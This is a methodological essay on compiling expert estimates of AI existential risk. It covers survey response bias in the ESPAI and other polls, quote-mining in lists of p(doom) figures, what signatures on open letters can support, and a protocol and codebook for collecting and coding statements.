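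Two experiments provide some evidence about the ignorance explanation. Field had each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions barely moved, whichever passage people read. That counts against the simplest version of the explanation, although a few minutes of reading may be too little to change opinions. Kestin and Soares asked the audience at a Harvard book event for its estimates before and after about an hour of talk and discussion. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. So hearing the arguments can raise newcomers' estimates, at least briefly. But before the talk, people who knew more about the subject gave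 no higher estimates than people who knew less, which counts against the ignorance explanation.

Each explanation is probably true of some people. An organiser could test them by paying a random half of a group of researchers to study the arguments for several weeks, then asking the whole group for their opinions again months later. Without such a test, it is unfair to dismiss either the sceptics as ignorant or the specialists as believers.

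### Groups that select themselves

That Harvard audience had come in March 2026 to hear Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), present his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who completed both questionnaires agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares this with two earlier polls that used the same sentence, in which 70% of American voters (2023) and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates (2024) agreed. Although the polls were taken in different years, they show that a compiler can find either about 40% or 93% agreement on one campus with identical wording.

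Safety researchers form another such group. In May 2021 a member of MIRI's staff sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at six organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, or who had recently left OpenAI. The total is approximate because one contact shared the questions in a channel of 85 people and estimated how many of them fitted that description. Forty-four people answered, none of whom gave DeepMind as their employer. Their median estimate was 20% for the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical safety research, and 30% for the chance that it would be drastically worse because AI systems failed to do what their deployers intended.

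The organiser had earlier predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would put the chance of a roughly similar outcome above 10%. Of the 19 researchers from those organisations who answered, 11 (58%) put it that high, which suggests that even someone who knows a community well can misjudge its opinions without a survey.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013, so their results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* show how the choice of group affects the answers. The groups were attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the field's hundred most cited living authors. The table compares their results with those of the other surveys. For these four groups, the last column gives the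 mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, which Müller and Bostrom described as an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Approached | Answered | Response rate | Probability of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% (mean) |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% (mean) |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% (mean) |
| Most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% (mean) |
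| Safety researchers, 2021 | about 117 | 44 | 38% | 20% and 30% (medians) |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | about 180 | 89 | 49% | 40–60% (median range) |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% (median) |

The surveys define the worst outcome differently, so the last column is only a rough guide. It would be misleading to rank the surveys by response rate alone, because the highest rate, 65%, came from people who had just attended AGI conferences that Müller and Bostrom hosted or organised. A response rate gives some indication of how well the answers represent the list, but not of whether the list represents the profession.

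The pooled figure is misleading too. Müller and Bostrom report an average of 18% across all the answers. The AGI group made up 20% of the people approached but 42% of those who answered, so the most worried group counted more than twice as much as its size would justify. Weighting each group by the number approached gives

(88 × 18% + 111 × 24% + 250 × 6% + 100 × 8%) / 549 ≈ 12%.

This is a third lower, though no individual's answer has changed. The 12% figure isn't correct for "AI experts" either, since there is no particular reason to expect nearly half of them to be Greek.

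### How ESPAI found its respondents

ESPAI's organisers avoided most of these problems by starting from a public list. In 2023 they collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before in NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR (machine learning conferences), AAAI or IJCAI (broader AI conferences), or JMLR (a journal). They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 1,607 of the messages bounced. They received 2,778 responses from the remaining 18,459 addresses, which gives the published response rate of 15%. The responses came from just under 13% of all the people on the list.

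In 2022, Grace and colleagues contacted a random half of the authors at only two of these venues, NeurIPS and ICML, which is the basis of Weiss-Blatt's complaint about two conferences. Using only those two probably made little difference. In 2023, 58% of respondents had published at one of them, and Grace and colleagues found that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample.

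The organisers also tried to attract people who had no strong feelings about AI risk. Their invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention danger. They offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, each with 5% of the addresses. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50. They announced the survey in advance, and most people then got four reminders in the nine days before it closed.

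Only 655 people answered the extinction item with the 100-year limit because the organisers assigned the wordings at random, not because more than 2,000 others skipped it. The 655 are therefore a fair sample of the respondents, but random assignment does not establish whether the respondents are a fair sample of the field.

### The people who stayed away

Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that almost any answer to the questions that assume HLMI could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as Mitchell usually does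 when strangers ask for extra work. Mitchell suspects that surveys like this attract junior people, and objects that the organisers left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

If busy people are missing, their absence matters only to the extent that their views differ from those of the people who answered, and Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes. The list also omits ethics conferences, a fault that would remain even if everyone on it replied. Dietterich's case is more troubling because he refused for a reason connected with his opinion. If many sceptics did the same, the respondents are more worried than the field as a whole.

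Grace replied to such criticisms in October 2025. She points out that people could see at most three pages before having to answer a question, and that only the third mentions extinction. 492 people opened the survey and left without answering. Even if all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share of people who gave 5% or more from 58% to 49%. Of those who began answering, 95% reached the end, so few sceptics could have quit in protest partway through.

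The figures for 2022, the round behind the famous claim, are much less reassuring. Only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey. Of the 559 who answered the "extremely bad" question, 48% gave a probability of 10% or more. If everyone was meant to get this question, as in 2023, then 179 people skipped it or left before reaching it. The share among all 738 could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 61%, and that range excludes people who never replied to the survey.

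Some critics suspect that funders bias the results. AI Impacts has taken money from organisations linked to effective altruism, many of whose supporters regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to introduce it. This is a good answer to the critics' charge, but Dietterich's concern is closer to the possibility that funders and organisers can honestly share a view of which questions are worth asking.

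The median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% among all respondents. Grace's best evidence that AI safety enthusiasts didn't produce this figure is that the median was the same among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about it.

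However, this gives no information about sceptics who saw the survey and refused. A median can also stay the same when the mix of answers changes, if many people choose the same round number. Suppose 40 people out of 100 answer below 5%, 25 answer exactly 5%, and 35 answer 10% or more. Removing the 15 most worried leaves the median at 5%, but the share at 10% or more falls from 35% to 24%. For the claim about a 10% risk, it would be more informative to compare that share between people who had thought a lot about the subject and people who had not.

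### How far non-response could move the result

With a 15% response rate and half of the respondents giving a probability of 5% or more, the worst-case limits on the true share, calculated as before, are 7.5% and 92.5%. The true share could be as low as 7.5% only if every worried researcher on the list answered and only about 8% of the rest did, which would mean worried researchers were about twelve times as likely to take part.

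It is more useful to ask what happens under milder assumptions. Let *p* be the share of respondents who hold the view, and suppose that people who hold it are *k* times as likely to answer as people who don't. The true share is then

*p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)).

If *p* is one half, this is 1/(1 + *k*), so with *k* = 2, a third of the field holds the view. For example, suppose 333 of 1,000 researchers are worried and 667 are not, and 22.5% of the worried and 11.25% of the others reply. Each side then sends 75 replies, so the response rate is 15% and the field appears evenly split.

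| How much likelier worried people are to answer | True share if 50% of respondents are at 5% or more | True share if 58% are |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% | 58% |
| 1.5 times | 40% | 48% |
| 2 times | 33% | 41% |
| 3 times | 25% | 32% |
| Two-thirds as likely | 60% | 67% |

The last column uses the 2023 result for the "extremely bad" question. The last row shows that the bias could run the other way.

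The organisers looked up demographic details for many of the people who didn't answer, which gives some idea of how large *k* might be. According to Grace, women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, and people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia at 84%. It would be surprising if private opinions about AI risk changed the response rate by a factor of 3, when a visible difference like gender goes with a factor of about 1.5 (1/0.66) and the invitation didn't mention risk.

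The demographic gaps have little effect on the results. Women were about 10% of the researchers but roughly 6.6% of the respondents. Even if the share answering 5% or more were 20 percentage points lower among women than among men, correcting for this gap would lower the overall share by only 0.7 points. People educated in Asia were also underrepresented, but correcting for that would raise the estimates, because those who did answer gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. Reweighting by gender or region can't, however, correct for sceptics refusing more often within every group.

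Grace mentions an informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, and she thinks even this is too high. If 10% is right, all of these refusers would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then a reported share of 50% falls to 46% and one of 58% falls to 53%. These corrections are small, but they rest on a very small poll.

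A 2019 survey by other researchers offers a different kind of check. Grace and colleagues report that it went to 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, of whom 524 (20%) took part. Its median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, less than half of ESPAI's usual 5%, even though it asked the same sort of people nearly the same question. The survey's date, four years before the 2023 ESPAI, doesn't seem to explain the gap, since ESPAI's median was already 5% in 2016. Most likely the median is unstable because so many people are choosing between small round numbers.

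The claim that a large minority of published AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is fairly secure, since it holds even if worried people were three times as likely to answer. The claim that the median researcher sees a 5% chance is less secure, because the share at 5% or more would fall below half if worried people were 1.4 times as likely to answer. The weakest claim is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance. Even on the wording that drew the highest answers in 2023, only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, and the true share would fall below half if worried people were about 4% more likely to answer.

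### Asking the people who did not answer

Researchers can learn what non-respondents think most directly by going back and asking them. Müller and Bostrom had particular reason to try, because their letter gave their names and said the results would appear in the forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. They had begged people to respond even if they considered the exercise "futile or misguided". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI and a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, still refused. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided.

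Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. Two of them expected human-level machines earlier than their group's average, and the third expected them earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected such machines later, but they rightly avoid drawing a confident conclusion. They compared only the dates, so the check doesn't show whether non-respondents held different views on catastrophe. People who answer after a personal email are also presumably the least determined refusers, so the check would miss someone like Dreyfus.

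In ESPAI's 2024 round, the organisers gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Out of tens of thousands of people, 12 are on record as giving reasons, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. On October 31, 2025, Grace still described them as "coming soon". They don't seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so anyone citing ESPAI today is citing opinions from October 2023 at the latest.

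A follow-up need not be large to be useful, but most of the people in it have to answer. Suppose the organisers of a survey like ESPAI choose 200 non-respondents at random and, with phone calls and better pay, get answers from 120 of them, of whom 48 are at 5% or more. Among all 200, the share is then at least 48/200, or 24%, and at most 128/200, or 64%. Combining this with the original respondents gives a range for the whole list of

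0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 24% ≈ 28% to 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 64% ≈ 62%,

plus some sampling error, instead of 7.5% to 92.5%. Grace herself suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. More money may not be enough, since the organisers had tried $100 the year before and it seemed, if anything, to lower the response rate.

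## Gathering public statements without quote-mining

Most compilers collect what people have already said in interviews, posts and open letters instead of sending out a questionnaire. This takes little work and brings in famous people who would never answer a survey. But a compiler has far more freedom than a survey organiser, and can choose the people, the occasions and where each quotation stops. Quote-mining is choosing or trimming statements so that they support a conclusion the people quoted did not express. Someone who copies numbers out of headlines can do it by accident.

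### How a statement gets onto a list

Collections of public statements overrepresent famous people. One online encyclopedia has a table of p(doom) values for 39 people, including a live streamer, a podcast host and two technology journalists. Most of the researchers who answered ESPAI will never appear in such a table, because no journalist has asked them for an estimate.

People who are willing to name a number are also more likely to be recorded. A forum user called bardoonii collected estimates from podcasts about AI safety and reported a range of 10% to 99%. After criticism, bardoonii conceded that sceptics rarely appear on those shows, and that when they do, they attack the premise instead of giving a number. People who refuse to give one are mostly left out of the record, though a few are included with entries that convey very little. The encyclopedia table lists Demis Hassabis of Google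 DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI at ">0%", which could mean one in a billion or 99%. Its footnotes describe the risk as "worth researching really carefully" (Hassabis) and "big enough to take seriously" (Altman).

Interviewers also influence what experts say. In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for the chance of AI "just wiping out humanity", and told him he could laugh the question off. According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, Hinton put it between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and then called it "not inconceivable". Those last two words circulated worldwide, usually without the question or the joke.

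A persistent interviewer can change an expert's answer. Beard and colleagues describe how the researcher David Manheim questioned infectious disease experts, who at first disputed that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why one couldn't, then had them imagine what such a disease would be like. By the end, only one still called it impossible. None would agree to be quoted, because they feared for their reputations, so a compiler of public statements would have missed their views both before and after the questioning.

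Media attention then affects which statements a compiler finds. Fortune (2026) gives view counts for three resignation posts by AI safety researchers and other laboratory staff. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, reached about a million views in 48 hours. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million. Jacob Coxon's, on leaving Anthropic in September 2026, passed 100 million within days, although Fortune calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to it. The counting periods differ, but not by enough to explain a gap that size. Anyone searching the news that autumn would have found Coxon repeatedly and might have missed Sharma.

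Finally, the compiler's purpose can affect which statements are included. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* mixes people's estimates with the odds of dying from a gunshot wound to the chest or from a year of weekly BASE jumping, and ends with an appeal to join the campaign. It also includes the one-in-six risk from a single pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, which takes a second, although most of the personal estimates have no stated period. The list's purpose is clear, but readers should expect a campaigner to look harder for alarming remarks than for reassuring ones.

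### Checking the lists against the originals

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes eleven named researchers and executives. In three cases it also includes what the interviewer said, which makes those entries easier to check than a number alone. The entries below come from that page or from the encyclopedia, whose footnotes give some of the original wording.

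| Person | Listed as | What the person was answering | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria Krakovna | 20% | The chance that Krakovna personally dies from AI before 2100 | "Off the top of my head" |
| Jan Leike | 10–90% | An interviewer offered this range as a guess at the interviewer's own p(doom), and Leike agreed | No event or date |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% | Which estimates of AI takeover Karnofsky would not call overconfident | Assumes that transformative AI arrives very soon |
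| Shane Legg | 5–50% | Human extinction from "badly done AI", within a year of roughly human-level AI | "I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this" |
| Emad Mostaque | 50% | Extinction over "an undefined time period" | Depends on "the approach we are taking right now" |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | That AI "turns out catastrophic" | Includes humans turning AI against humanity |

Leike and Karnofsky have the same entry in the encyclopedia table, but Leike was describing his own view, while Karnofsky was describing opinions he had little sympathy for. Someone who thinks the chance of takeover is 15% could object to an estimate of 5%. Krakovna's question is about one particular researcher being killed in an AI disaster, not about humanity, although such a disaster would most likely kill many others.

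Legg's entry has the worst dating error. The encyclopedia dates his answer to May 2025, but he wrote it in May 2011; 2025 is the year an editor retrieved the page. The error makes a remark from before the modern boom in neural networks look like the recent judgement of Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. The book's website has the right year.

Different lists give Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, a figure of 10%, 20%, 46% or 50%. The 10%, from 2019, is his estimate of how much worse failure to align AI makes the future in expectation. That could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or the certain loss of a tenth. In April 2023 he gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period. The 50% comes from an encyclopedia that rounded up the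 46%. None of the four is an unconditional probability of extinction by a calendar date.

Aird (2020), Michael Aird's database of estimates, handles the oldest of Christiano's numbers well. It has separate columns for what is being estimated and when, and its notes include Christiano's own warning, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." Another column shows whether Aird had properly read the source, which in some cases Aird had not. Aird left out a well-known figure from the Stern Review on climate change because its author had not meant it as an estimate, and invited people to point out anything he had misread.

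The warnings are sometimes lost when estimates are copied. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, which draws heavily on Aird's database, lists a 5% estimate from 2020 as the latest by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, although Aird had noted that Shah seemed to have moved to about 9% that year. It also marks Christiano's 10% as his latest, even though he had published the newer figures seven months earlier. AI Impacts labels the page an incomplete early draft that may contain errors, and its column for superseded views is a very good idea. The column works for Joseph Carlsmith, whose much-cited 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070 has appeared beside its replacement, "greater than 10%", since he revised it in 2022.

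Converting remarks into percentages can misrepresent sceptics too. The encyclopedia lists LeCun at "<0.01%", with the note "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out", and PauseAI's list attaches a similar note to its own percentage for him. Aird records Toby Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet by 2120 as about 0.0001%. If that's the right benchmark, LeCun's remark implies an upper limit a hundred times lower than the encyclopedia's. LeCun probably wasn't calculating a probability, though, which is a reason to print the remark without a number.

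The same pages can also misreport surveys. The book's website opens with a survey of "738 attendees" of two conferences, 48% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. This is the 2022 ESPAI, whose respondents had published at the conferences but hadn't necessarily attended. The 48% is a share of only those who answered that question. PauseAI lists a mean from 44 safety researchers in 2021 but doesn't say which of the survey's two questions it comes from.

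All these compilers know that the numbers are hard to compare. PauseAI warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. The sharpest warning is a long footnote on the book's website, which objects that a single p(doom) hides whether someone thinks the world *can't* prevent catastrophe or merely *won't*, and that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers "like baseball cards". The entry for PauseAI's founder illustrates the first objection, with a note explaining that the other 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, flags people who lead or co-founded companies that build frontier AI, and warns against direct comparison. These warnings help, but someone who copies one row into a slide leaves them out, so the row itself needs to include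 the event, date and main condition.

### Hinton's two estimates

Hinton gave a much fuller answer in June 2024, in a session with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. He said he thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is lower. When he allowed for the opinions of everybody he knew, he arrived at "sort of 10 to 20%". He added that humanity had a good chance of surviving.

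The book's website quotes only Hinton's higher figure. It accurately describes this as his personal estimate but doesn't mention that Hinton himself adjusts it downward. Axios reported his 10–20% figure for extinction and left out the higher one. Neither misquoted him, but the encyclopedia does best because it gives both figures and labels them "independent impression" and "all-things-considered".

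PauseAI gives another version of Hinton's estimate, that he "recently said 'Kinda 50-50' on good outcomes for humanity" after earlier mentioning 10%. A future can fail to be good without anyone going extinct, so this is not a 50% chance of doom, though it is easy to misread that way. In December 2024 he gave 10–20% for human extinction within three decades, which is a narrower event than an existential threat with no date.

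Which of Hinton's two 2024 figures belongs in a compilation depends on the compilation's purpose. The figure above 50% reflects how dangerous AI looks to him on his own reading of the evidence, while 10–20%, which takes account of other people's opinions, is the probability he considers reasonable to act on. Shah's 5%, like Hinton's higher figure, was his opinion before updating on others' views. It would be a mistake to compare these independent figures with other people's adjusted ones. Combining adjusted figures also causes trouble, because each already contains other people's opinions. Compilers should check which kind of figure they have, but most can't tell because few interviewers ask.

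### Hubinger, cut both ways

Coxon wrote in his resignation post that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes Hubinger's own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The two deadlines are about six years apart, since the decade ends in 2030 and ten years from the post is September 2036.

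Within two days, the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, had attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and attached Coxon's deadline to it. The body of the article keeps the two men's statements separate, so a compiler who read past the headline would have caught the mistake. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changed "more than 10%" to "10%" and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the sentence SiliconANGLE quotes. "More than 10%" is only a lower bound, so Hubinger's estimate could be 11% or 60%.

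Maxwell did keep Hubinger's statement that the risk from models that exist today is "low", which Axios dropped. The statement appears in the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Hubinger worried that AI might soon develop and improve itself to the point where it threatened humanity. Dwivedi's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'* also reports both points.

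If a compiler prints only the first half of Hubinger's statement, readers may think that a senior safety researcher considers today's chatbots a serious threat to humanity. If a compiler prints only the second half, the entry becomes "Anthropic's alignment science lead: risk from existing models is low", and could be listed among experts who think fears about AI are overblown. Every word would be genuine, but the list would imply nearly the opposite of Hubinger's view.

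The halves are consistent because they concern different systems. The second also tells a careful reader how not to use the first. A 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly, comes to

1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year.

Hardly anyone would call a one-in-a-hundred chance that AI will kill everybody this year "low", so Hubinger presumably expects most of the danger to come late in the decade, from systems that don't exist yet. Annualising his estimate to compare it with others would contradict the rest of his post.

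### What a signature can support

Open letters seem to avoid these problems, since everybody signs the same words. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked signatories of the 2023 pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, of which 21 were interviews and most of the rest were answers to short questionnaires.

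Almost none of these 37 signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. They signed to give cautious companies some cover, to push regulators into acting, or to get the public's attention. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. Many were more troubled by misinformation, fraud, job losses or careless engineering than by extinction, though a few, such as the software researcher James Koppel, worried most about existential risk. All 37 agreed that companies were developing AI too fast.

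The study is itself easy to quote-mine. Its summary of findings uses the phrase "Nor did a large majority" to describe how many contributors envisioned the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Struckman and Kupiec probably mean that most did not, but the phrase only rules out a large majority, so it would be true even if 55% had. They also took the rest of the sentence from one anonymous respondent. The sentence is therefore poor support for a headline such as "Most signatories don't fear an AI apocalypse".

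The sample is too limited to support such a headline. About a quarter of the people approached took part, MIT is overrepresented, and the letter had more than 50,000 signatures by then. Early signers whom the Future of Life Institute had approached personally may differ from people who signed later on a website. The most basic limit, which Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge, is that they heard only from signatories and so learned nothing about people who shared the concern but rejected the letter. Still, the 37 interviews are enough to show that you can't tell from a signature why someone signed.

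The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* contains much less to disagree with. Its stated purpose was to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts take them seriously. It leaves out how likely extinction is, when it might happen, and what anyone should do about it. A compiler should also check who is being counted, because the Center labels some signatories "AI Scientists" and others "Other Notable Figures", a group that includes a congressman, a constitutional lawyer and even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

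In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. The request is concrete, but the letter is vague about the danger. It mentions a real risk that capabilities outrun human understanding or control, but not extinction, and it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admires this as a trade-off between how much a letter says and how many people will sign it, and calls one of its phrases "maximally ambiguous on purpose". Soares complained that the same ambiguity plays down the danger.

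The signatories' comments show that the letter's wording allowed people with different views on slowing AI development to sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down". A colleague who posts as viemccoy is "not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary but thinks there should be a plan. Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* described the letter in passing as "calling for the pace of AI development to be controlled". Gao might accept that description, but Ball's statement supports only having the option to slow down.

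An early count found the names of 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's on the letter. The denominators came from LinkedIn and cover all staff, including those outside research. Employees who did not sign cannot be counted as opponents, because nobody has published how many of them saw the letter or declined to sign. A compiler also cannot add the two letters' signatures together to count worried experts, because Dario Amodei, Anca Dragan, John Schulman, Dawn Song and Wojciech Zaremba signed both.

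### A protocol for collecting statements

The review by Beard and colleagues is the best model for a more careful compilation. They gathered 67 claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroids to AI, and sorted them by the method that produced each number. They then rated the methods, from "very low" to "high", on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness. Individual opinion scored low to medium for rigour and very low for its treatment of uncertainty. Every source on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

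A compilation about AI therefore needs to sort opinions more finely, by the method behind them. Carlsmith's original 5% is the product of the probabilities of six conditional steps, from whether it becomes feasible to build certain advanced systems (65%) to whether the resulting loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe (95%). A critic can change one step and recalculate. Nobody can do that with Krakovna's 20%, and she would probably agree. This sorting is separate from coding, which groups opinions by what people believe.

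Even this review needs checking. Aird noticed that its appendix describes 2008 conference estimates as having no time frame, although the original questions seem to have specified 2100. He also suspects that the review treats one author's figure for global catastrophe as one for extinction. The following protocol would catch most such errors, along with the ones described above.

1. Fix the inclusion rules before searching. Start from a list of people, such as everyone who gave an invited talk at certain conferences in the past three years, and decide which events count. Someone who has said nothing still gets a row.
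2. Keep a search log of the places searched, the terms, the dates and the number of results read. Look for "AI risk overblown" as diligently as for "AI extinction".
3. Save the surrounding text, at least a paragraph or a minute of video on either side. Hinton's 10–20% came right after his "more than 50%".
4. Copy the question word for word, and note whether the interviewer suggested a number.
5. Record when the person spoke, and put the date of retrieval in a different column.
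6. Keep superseded estimates, but mark them and link each to its replacement.
7. Record refusals with the reasons given, and don't convert them into numbers.
8. Send each entry to the speaker for confirmation. Struckman and Kupiec did this with all their interviewees. If a speaker wants to soften an old remark, print the original and the correction, with both dates.

The rule about refusals can change the result a lot. Suppose a compiler starts with 40 names and finds 15 estimates: 2, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 20, 30, 50, 50, 70, 80 and 90%. The median is 20%. Ten more people have dismissed the idea without giving a number, and the other 15 have never spoken about it. If the ten would all have answered below 2%, the median of the 25 people with a known view is 10%. The compiler shouldn't invent answers for the ten, but can report that 15 people gave numbers with a median of 20%, ten dismissed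 the idea without giving a number, and 15 were silent.

Under these rules, an entry for Hubinger might look like this before he has seen it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic (employed by a company that builds frontier AI) |
| Date of statement | September 8, 2026 |
| Prompt | Reply to Coxon's resignation post; no interviewer |
| Event | AI kills all humans |
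| Deadline | "Within the next decade", so about September 2036 |
| Probability | Above 10%; no upper limit given |
| Stated conditions | None in the quoted sentence |
| Qualification | Risk from current models is "low"; the worry is about future systems that improve themselves |
| Method | Personal judgement; no calculation shown |
| Adjusted for others' views? | Unknown; ask |
| Confirmed by speaker | Not yet |

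## Coding what experts said

Hubinger's entry is faithful to what he wrote, but a compiler with forty such entries has to sort them before counting them. Coding means assigning statements to categories by written rules. The compiler's own opinions easily get into the data at this stage, because someone has to decide whether a remark about losing control of AI belongs with remarks about extinction.

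### Writing the codebook

The compiler first has to choose whether to count people, statements or reasons. Hubinger would count as one worried expert, as two statements (one alarming and one reassuring), or as one entry under the reason "AI that improves itself". To say how many experts are worried, the compiler has to count people, because otherwise someone who gives ten interviews counts ten times.

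The next step is to write a codebook, which lists the codes with a definition and examples for each. Borderline examples are the most useful, because coders can classify a clear case such as "human extinction" without help. What people believe, how concerned they are, what they would prioritize, which policies they support, and whether they have said anything at all need separate codes, but compilers of opinion on AI tend to merge them. Struckman and Kupiec prepared a short questionnaire for signatories of the pause letter that separates several of these. It has different items on whether the letter reflected the person's own thoughts, whether a moratorium is necessary, whether one will happen, and whether AGI is likely within a lifetime.

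| Code | Borderline example | How to code it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | "Superintelligence is more than 25 years away" | A belief about timing, none about danger |
| Concern | "Nothing, it's just a software" | No concern, which is different from no answer |
| Priority | A signature under the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement | High priority for extinction risk, no probability |
| Policy support | An OpenAI employee who signed the July 2026 letter but is "not in favor of stopping" | Supports preparing to pace AI development, opposes a halt |
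| Silence | A respondent who leaves the box blank | Silent, not unconcerned |

Coders then practise on a small sample, compare results, rewrite the unclear rules and try again on fresh material. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a review of 153 papers on human–computer interaction, used four such rounds of ten papers each. It reports agreement separately for each of its four questions, so readers can see which one coders agreed on least.

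After training, the coders work independently, preferably without seeing the speaker's name, since anyone who knows that a sentence is Hinton's will expect it to express worry. They should measure their agreement before discussing disputed cases. Discussion is still worthwhile afterwards if someone records the decisions. In *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), for example, the main coder took unclear cases to the whole team and updated the codebook. The team also published the coded data, so critics who dislike the categories can sort the papers again.

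### What worries AI researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report on the University College London (UCL) survey that Karanam described. They asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and coded 3,718 answers. They placed only 3.4% under existential risk and called this a corrective to the focus of "AI safety" on long-term, speculative dangers. Karanam, the main coder, concluded that most of these researchers were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios.

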